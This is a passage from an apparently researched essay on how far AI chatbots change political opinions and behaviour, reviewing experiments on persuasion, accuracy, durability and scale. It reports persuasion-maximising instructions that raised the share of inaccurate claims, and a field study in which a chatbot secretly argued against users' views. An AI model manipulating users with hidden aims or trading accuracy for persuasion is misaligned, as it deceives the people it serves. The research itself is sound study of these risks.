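The first row is projected from the trend across models of different sizes. Among commercial models alone, size made no reliable difference, because their developers also train them in different ways after the main stage of training. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the projected gain from a hundred times more computing power. An ordinary update could therefore make a company's earlier test of its chatbot out of date.

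In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

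The researchers also gave the models different instructions, and telling them to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which links a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about political messages aimed at individuals. But even a model without this information could read what the person typed and respond to it, so the experiment measured only the benefit of knowing more in advance.

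People seem to be persuaded more when they can reply. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these advantages as 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.9 is about 48 per cent of 6.1. For both models, the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

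To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers looked at the combinations of model, training and instructions they expected to be most persuasive. These combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations, and found that instructions that produced more claims also produced larger changes of opinion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

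A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim for accuracy, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 per cent of claims counted as accurate. But the instruction that made the newer GPT-4o most persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

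The false claims don't seem to explain why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy also has exceptions, since imitating persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion.

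People were poor at noticing when a persuader was less accurate. In the later experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Rational persuasion would require people to check dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour, which few can do.

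A developer could require an AI to be accurate instead of relying on users to check its claims. This can help a great deal when the AI is arguing for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that telling models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But most of the 707 political positions can be supported with plenty of true facts. On such topics, an accuracy rule would leave people better informed but might not reduce how far an AI could move them.

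### AI against expert humans

Earlier research suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies and found a difference of 0.02 SD in AI's favour (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of the comparisons people read a single message rather than having a conversation. Tadepalli reasonably treats the result as a summary of earlier research that no longer describes newer models in live conversation.

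The newer evidence comes from 18,978 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues arranged between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders competed for bonuses of up to £1,000 and knew the issues in advance, but they had to type their replies live because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting.

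AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public, and 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

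AI also raised more money than human canvassers. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers increased it by about 7p. The confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the AI's effect could be much more or much less than three times theirs. The 14.7p difference between them is more certain. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, an advantage they didn't have here.

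All these figures are based on people's answers just after the conversation. Months later, most of the effect on opinions had gone. The comparison also involved strangers communicating by text, so it doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

### Slowing the AI down

Better arguments may not be the main reason for the AI's lead. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes formal debates between a language model and human experts. Judges rated the model about equal to the humans on convincingness, evidence and originality. It won 51.2 per cent of its debates and came sixth out of 21. The study measured the quality of debating, not changes of opinion, so this evidence is indirect.

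One possible explanation for AI's persuasiveness is throughput, or how much text a persuader produces per reply and per minute. In the contest with expert humans, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, compared with 54 words and 95 seconds for elite debaters. To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave an AI targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, based on the debaters' pace in the first experiment.

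The delay was easy to impose, because the software could simply hold back each reply. Length was harder, since some models kept exceeding the word limit and others fell short of it. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

where

- ℓ is the number of words per message to ask for that day,
- E is the average length they wanted by the end,
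- M is the model's average length so far,
- p is the share of the planned conversations already completed.

Suppose a model has completed 40 per cent of its conversations, averaging 61 words. To finish with an overall average of 51, it must average (51 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6, or about 44 words, for the rest. The correction worked fairly well, and the final average was 55 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
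|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The elite debaters' gap is larger here than the 4.6 points above because it comes from the first experiment alone. The coached debaters and the AI at human pace were practically tied, and this is the important comparison.

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference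 in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

This is good evidence that throughput matters, but the experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show whether short replies would be enough on their own or whether the pause helped by giving people time to think of objections. It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each one may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last process would be closer to manipulation on accounts such as Sunstein's, because people would reflect less on the arguments themselves.

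The size of the reduction matters as much as the tie when setting a budget. Unrestricted AI moved people about 14 points in these experiments, so the limit removed roughly 30 per cent of the effect while cutting words per message by about 80 per cent. Going from 37 claims to 12 means halving the number about 1.6 times, which works out at about 2.6 points per halving. If that pattern continued, removing another 2.6 points would mean allowing only six claims. The UK experiments, which used 200-word messages, also suggest that a short text can keep much of the effect.

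A developer could also make up some of the loss by choosing words more carefully. When the researchers had open models send the most persuasive of several replies, persuasion rose by 2.3 points but the number of claims rose by only about one. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about a seventh of the gain.

### Advertisements and a result that doesn't fit

Political campaigns already try to change people's minds, so their current methods are a useful comparison for AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The chatbots discussed raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour, or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

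In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people supporting the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had replaced the video on that issue with a blank page. These figures are changes in the share of people, whereas the UK experiments measured points on a rating scale.

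The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison therefore shows that a conversation persuades people more than an advertisement, but not that it persuades them more per minute of attention.

The second experiment tested newer models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was the same on both issues.

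Chen and colleagues also tried the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in the UK, and the results varied by model.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect. It had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in the first experiment, so the result is unlikely to be chance. When the researchers had another model rate 4,790 conversations, the use of explicit sources and numbers had no clear link to how much people changed. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. That doesn't prove such suggestions persuade, since a chatbot may be more likely to make them to people who already agree with it.

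The two sets of results may be compatible, because rating the use of sources and numbers differs from counting claims, and because Hackenburg and colleagues told all their models to use information in the opinion contests against experts. But the American results weaken the idea that factual content is a reliable measure of influence across products. A regulator who limited sources and statistics would have restricted the less persuasive form of GPT-5 but not the more persuasive one.

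### What a limit would cost

A company can count words and seconds in every conversation, which makes them easier to budget than beliefs. But the same limits apply to everything else a chatbot does. A first-time buyer who needs a 600-word explanation of her mortgage would need 12 replies at 51 words each, and at 92 seconds per reply she would spend more than 18 minutes waiting. Without the limits, she could get the whole explanation at once and read it in about three minutes.

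The limit would also remove true information. If four in five claims are accurate, as in the UK experiments, a conversation with 37 claims contains about 30 accurate ones and 7 inaccurate ones. Cutting it to 12 claims would remove about 20 accurate ones and five inaccurate ones. Losing some of those 20 may do no harm, since Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. But the fall in how much people felt they had learned suggests that many would miss them.

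Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. If further experiments showed that short replies reduce persuasion even without a delay, a company could keep its chatbot fast. If the delay caused most of the reduction, the company could keep the full explanations and add a pause. Limiting the total length of replies in a conversation might also work better than limiting each reply, because a user who gets a short answer can keep asking for more.

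The downside would be even smaller if the limit applied only when a chatbot argues for one side of a political question. The researchers tested that situation, since they instructed their models to persuade. Their results don't show how much the limit would reduce the influence of an assistant that is only answering questions. Arguing and answering can be hard to separate in practice. A resident who asks what the road charge would cost her wants an explanation, but the answer may change her vote.

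## Whether the effect lasts, changes behaviour and appears in ordinary use

A resident who supports the road charge after talking to a chatbot may change back before polling day, or may not bother to vote. Outside an experiment, she might never have discussed the charge with a chatbot. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't detect any of this, because researchers pay people to discuss an assigned topic and ask for their opinion again within minutes. A few studies have contacted people weeks later, recorded what they did, or given them a chatbot to use for their own purposes.

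### A month later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after the first of their UK experiments on political opinions. Conversations with GPT-4o had initially moved people by roughly nine points, and three or four points remained. The remaining share was 36 per cent for conversations on ten policy issues and 42 per cent for conversations on a much wider set. The follow-up covered only GPT-4o, and the effects of more persuasive models may fade faster or slower.

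A single follow-up also can't show how the effect faded. If 40 per cent of a chat's effect remains after 30 days, the effect may have shrunk by about 3 per cent every day, or 60 per cent of it may have vanished within a day and the rest may be permanent.

| Days after the chat | Steady fading | Overnight drop, then no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 4 |

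If the chat takes place three days before an election, the steady fade leaves more than twice as much influence on polling day as the overnight drop. Over a year, the overnight drop has the larger total under Kanwal and Tran's budget, which adds up the gap from the baseline at every step. With daily steps, the overnight drop uses about 1,470 points and the steady fade about 330. Another follow-up, three days after the chat, would show which pattern the effect follows.

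In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence tailored to their reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later.

The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs"* reports that the published analysis didn't apply the screening criteria as described, and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The journal was evaluating those results when it published the notice. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that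 found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This makes it unlikely that the coding error created the effect.

Durability might depend on the topic. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may rarely hear anyone defend it again, whereas someone who changes her mind about immigration or taxes will hear the other side from politicians, newspapers and friends within days. Policy opinions also depend partly on values, which a chatbot's facts may not change. But the two studies also used different models, participants and follow-up periods, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the topic matters. A better study would randomly assign participants to discuss either a conspiracy theory or a policy with the same model, and contact them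 all again after the same interval.

The type of argument may also matter. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tested a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for legal kidney markets and free trade using appeals to overall benefit, appeals to moral duty, emotional appeals or stories. Most of the changes lasted a week, but after seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect. The four types taken together still had one after eighteen weeks. One possible explanation is that every type had a small lasting effect, but each group was too small to reveal it.

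The thesis also found that people with vivid memories of the conversation had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People who keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it can no longer check those reasons, so an opinion formed through rational persuasion may become hard to reconsider.

Participants also drop out before follow-ups end. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 Italians to their study, but only 814 completed all four weekly conversations. Dropout biases the result if those who leave differ from those who stay.

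A follow-up survey can overstate how much of an effect lasts if the people who kept more of it are also more likely to respond. In an invented example, 1,000 people talk to a chatbot. Half enjoy it, move 14 points and still keep 7 of them a month later. The other half find it tedious, move 6 points and keep 1. The average effect falls from 10 points to 4, so the true durability is 40 per cent. If 400 of those who enjoyed the chat answer the follow-up but only 200 of the others do, respondents average 5 points, and durability appears to be 50 per cent. Researchers can reduce the error by calculating the immediate effect from the same 600 people, which gives 11.3 points and a durability of 44 per cent. They can also assume that everyone who left went back to their old opinion, which gives an average of 3 points and a cautious lower estimate of 30 per cent.

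### Petitions and donations

A short-lived change of opinion can have lasting results if the person acts on it straight away, for example by signing a petition. In the petition experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and actions among 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average, and the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

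| Outcome | Experiment | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | First | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition | Second | +19.7 percentage points |
| Kept a donation with the petition's organisers instead of switching charity | First | +11.3 percentage points |
| Gave earnings to the organisers instead of another charity | Second | +6.1 percentage points |
| Amount donated from a bonus | First | +8p |
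| Clicks on a dull task that raised money | First | +2.3 out of a possible 100 |
| Support for the petition | Second | +0.15 SD |
| Support for the organisers | Second | +0.18 SD |

The result for clicks was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The other effects on behaviour are harder to dismiss, and AI also beat professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising contest. Still, signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address. Effects on getting vaccinated or changing diet, which require much more of people, could be far smaller.

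The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three types of conversation. Across these 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

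These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 combinations, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies it is −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate link is quite possible. The correlations also compare chatbots rather than people, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

The effect of one instruction is more convincing. When the researchers told models to provide information about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD under other instructions. Signing rose by about the same amount in both cases, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture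 of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Part of the explanation is that the two effects came from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The researchers found that this wasn't simply because supporters had no room left on the attitude scale. Someone who already agrees may need only a push to act, rather than the facts that can persuade an opponent.

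A cap on attitude change would miss that push. In the first experiment, a limit of 0.1 SD would have blocked the information instruction but allowed the others, which produced just as many signatures.

### Three national elections

Opinions about candidates should be harder to change than opinions about little-known petitions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

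*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts the pro-Trump chatbot's effect on Harris supporters at just over two points. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged ten points, according to a copy of the Smithsonian article on Brewminate. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics, the shifts were roughly 10 to 14 points.

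The psychedelics result fits the pattern in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, where campaigns changed more votes on ballot measures than in contests between parties. But the Canadian and Polish elections were also contests between parties, so party labels can't be the whole explanation. Voters' familiarity with the candidates may also play a part. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump is famous for inspiring strong opinions. A chatbot could tell an American voter little that was new about him in six minutes.

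About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, close to the 36 to 42 per cent that remained in the UK. For the Trump voters, that would be about 1.3 of the original 3.9 points. Even the immediate shift may have changed few votes, because someone who rates Harris at 4 out of 100 instead of zero will still vote for Trump. Another referee therefore asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale. The referee also asked how many had dropped out by the one-month follow-up.

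The referees reviewed an earlier version that covered only the United States. One pointed out that it did not measure real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

To be persuaded by a message, a person has to receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Laboratory experiments mostly measure acceptance, because nearly everyone in the treatment group receives the message.

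*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), posted in late November, reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, so whether they received the arguments was left largely to chance. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

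The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD over the eight weeks, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about 11 times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

That conclusion is plausible for chatbots that wait for the subject to come up, and it agrees with Tadepalli's doubts about laboratory results. But 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the group, including any who never mentioned the policy. If one user in ten raised it and the chatbot persuaded those users as strongly as the open conversation did, the average would be 0.036 SD, close to Kalla's result. If every user raised it, the secret arguments were only about a tenth as effective as the open conversation.

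Some of the effect could also have faded before it was measured. The chatbot could make its secret arguments at any point in the eight weeks, while the open conversation came at the end. If effects fade steadily to 40 per cent of their original size after a month, an argument made at a random moment would have lost about half its effect by the final day. The result would then be consistent with one user in five having had a conversation as persuasive as the open one.

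Chance also makes the estimated effect of the secret arguments uncertain. Three equal groups would have about 1,050 people each. Even if people's earlier answers explained 80 per cent of the differences between their later ones, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about 0.04 SD. The true effect of the secret arguments could then be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. Even at twice the estimate, it would be well below the effect of the open conversation.

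To separate weak persuasion from rare exposure, researchers would first need to count how many users raised the policy and how often. They could then compare the final opinions of users who raised it with the modified chatbot and users who raised it with the unmodified one. The two chatbots behave identically until the policy first comes up, so the choice of chatbot shouldn't affect who raises it. Comparing users who raised the policy with users who didn't wouldn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably differ from people who ask it for recipes.

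If 30% of users in each group raised the policy, the effect among them would be 0.034/0.3, or about 0.11 SD, roughly a third of the open conversation's effect. Both explanations would then be partly right. A follow-up experiment could measure the effects of exposure and secrecy separately by having some chatbots bring up the policy themselves and some admit their aim.

The answer affects which products deserve attention. A biased assistant is less worrying if secret arguments are weak even when people encounter them. If they are strong but rare, the danger is greater on subjects that users often bring up, such as health, shopping or relationships. It is also greater on services that show people political content they didn't ask for. The experiment on X's algorithmic feed is some evidence for this, but a feed of posts differs from a chatbot in too many ways to settle the question.

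### When laboratory figures are too high or too low

For political opinions, a limit on persuasion based on laboratory figures would usually be too strict, because most users rarely discuss a given issue with a chatbot and the effect fades. Suppose a chatbot moves people ten points in a test, but only one user in ten discusses the issue with it and 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month. The average effect across all users after that month is 0.4 points. The laboratory figure would be much more accurate for a user who discusses the issue at length just before an election.

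Laboratory figures can also be too low, because a single chat can't show the effect of hearing the same advice every week. If each weekly conversation moves a user by one point and each effect fades steadily to 40 per cent of its original size after a month, she will have moved about 4.3 points after the eighth conversation, and the total will eventually level off at just over five. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong, because Carrillo and colleagues found that people's convictions stayed fairly stable over four weekly chats. Kalla's small average also doesn't suggest a large build-up, at least on a policy that users may seldom have mentioned.

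The bias is hardest to predict for behaviour. A test of attitudes can understate the effect of a chatbot that is good at getting supporters to act, and overstate the effect of one that persuades opponents who then do nothing. A regulator who cares about signatures or votes would have to measure those directly, among people who use the product for their own reasons.

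## Whether small effects add up over many users

A chatbot that changes one vote in a thousand hardly affects the average user, but with ten million users it changes ten thousand votes. The total depends on four quantities:

net changes = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that lasts

Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text voters, and Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would get replies from 17,000. If a conversation raised support for the candidate by 5 percentage points, the campaign would win over 850 of them. If 40 per cent of that effect remained on polling day, about the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month, about 340 of those 850 would still support the candidate.

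The multiplication works only if each figure describes the people who got through the previous stage. If those who reply to campaign texts are mostly loyal supporters, few of them are left to persuade, and an estimate of 5 points is too high. Also, in the campaign Tadepalli cites, only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. If nobody else changed their mind, the total would be 34 to 68.

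### Attention is the scarce part

Other campaigns had similar response rates. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that a group supporting a liberal judge sent AI messages to more than 1.1 million "undecided" voters and that just over 10,000 (0.9 per cent) replied. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a partner at a texting firm says it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred messages. He also says that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. Both figures could be right if the firm texts each person several times.

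Campaign chatbots could handle far more replies than they get. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that they can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

An assistant that people already use doesn't have to win their attention. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of American adults, or about 62 million people, use chatbots daily. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of adults said in October that they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. That was 15 per cent of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey. The table assumes that 15 per cent of daily users also ask about elections, and that every assistant they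 use favours the same side.

| | Texting campaign | Everyday assistants |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 62,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1.7% | 15% |
| Effect per conversation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share that lasts | 40% | 40% |
| Net changes | 340 | 186,000 |

The assistants' total is about 550 times larger because they reach 62 times as many people, and those people are nearly nine times as likely to engage. Better arguments couldn't close this gap, because even if everyone who replied to the texting chatbot were persuaded and stayed persuaded, that would be only 17,000 people, less than a tenth of the assistants' total. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that exposure to digital content in general varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

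If 15 per cent of the assistants' users engage and their views shift by 5 points, the average shift across all users is 0.75 points before any fading. This is close to the estimate of 1 point from Kalla's field experiment, though that estimate is uncertain.

The share who engage is also hard to estimate. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics a week. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.3 million public conversations with AI. ChatGPT alone received 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If only 1 per cent were political, that would be 180 million a week worldwide, nearly 300 times the firm's estimate.

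Much of this gap may come from different definitions of "political". Zu includes help with immigration forms and complaints to government agencies, and found that people mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents. An assistant has little chance to change someone's vote while helping with a form, but a much better chance when someone asks how to choose a candidate. Of those using chatbots for election information, 40 per cent asked this, which is about 3 per cent of American adults, or eight million people.

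### What it costs to persuade a voter

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated what a campaign would pay to persuade one voter with a chatbot. Simon gives the published range as $48 to $75, compared with $100 for conventional methods. In the preprint, where the upper figure is $74, they calculated the estimate by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the effect on that person.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
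|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The 5-point effect is what remained about a month after a conversation, so it already allows for fading. A campaign video had a similar effect in the same experiment, but Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1 per cent of the video's effect, because participants were told to watch carefully. They made no such reduction for the chatbot.

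The comparison depends almost entirely on that choice. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. At the median, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since someone who types a reply is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta did, so the chatbot's effect probably needs some reduction too.

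The chatbots in the study were also older and less persuasive than current ones. Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments found an immediate effect of 20.3 points on the same immigration policy, up from about 13. If the same share of that effect lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall to between about $31 and $47.

Running the model costs only about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all of the chatbot's cost is for recruiting people. A company whose assistant people already use doesn't have to pay for recruitment. With the same 5-point effect, it could persuade a voter for about a dollar.

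Conventional advertising is easier to expand. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough to win 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta ad to half of all American adults might win 57,000 votes, but under 1 per cent of those who saw the paid version of the ad had a conversation of at least two messages.

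### What the midterms could have shown

A chatbot's effect could easily be too small to show up in an election result. This weakens Tadepalli's argument that if AI campaigning had worked, the Republicans, who bought most of the AI-generated ads, would have beaten their polls. In the April race in Wisconsin, a 5-point effect on 10,000 people would have changed 500 votes, or less than 0.05 per cent of the voters the group texted. Polls routinely miss by several points, and the liberal judge won easily, so the result would have looked the same however persuasive the chatbot was.

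Even a large experiment could have missed the effect. If the group had randomly texted half of the 1.1 million voters, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 0.19 points, four times the expected effect. A better design would be to text everyone, have the chatbots discuss something neutral with a random half, and compare only the people who replied. With 5,000 replying in each half, the margin would be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect if they all said how they voted.

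### One model, one direction

The total number of changed minds doesn't show whether the changes cancel out. Suppose 10,000 canvassers each push voters 5 points to the left or right at random. The average push across all voters will typically be about 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. If copies of one model replace the canvassers and all push voters 5 points in the same direction, the average is 5 points.

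Real canvassers share some biases, and different models aren't identical. Statisticians describe the cases in between by asking how many independent sources would give an equally reliable average:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are the same.

Forecasting provides some evidence on ρ, because researchers can check predictions against what happened. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not add much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the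 formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent sources.

Spiro puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, a thousand people count as only about five independent sources, so human errors don't fully cancel either. The estimates for models are also open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the apparent similarity between models can almost disappear with a different baseline for how often independent models would agree. For example, the baseline could account for models making the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone.

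Shared errors affect public opinion only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for language models' influence on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared and detected none. But the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because the forecasters were much more accurate. Ordinary voters may rely on chatbots more. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

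### Opponents, friends and close votes

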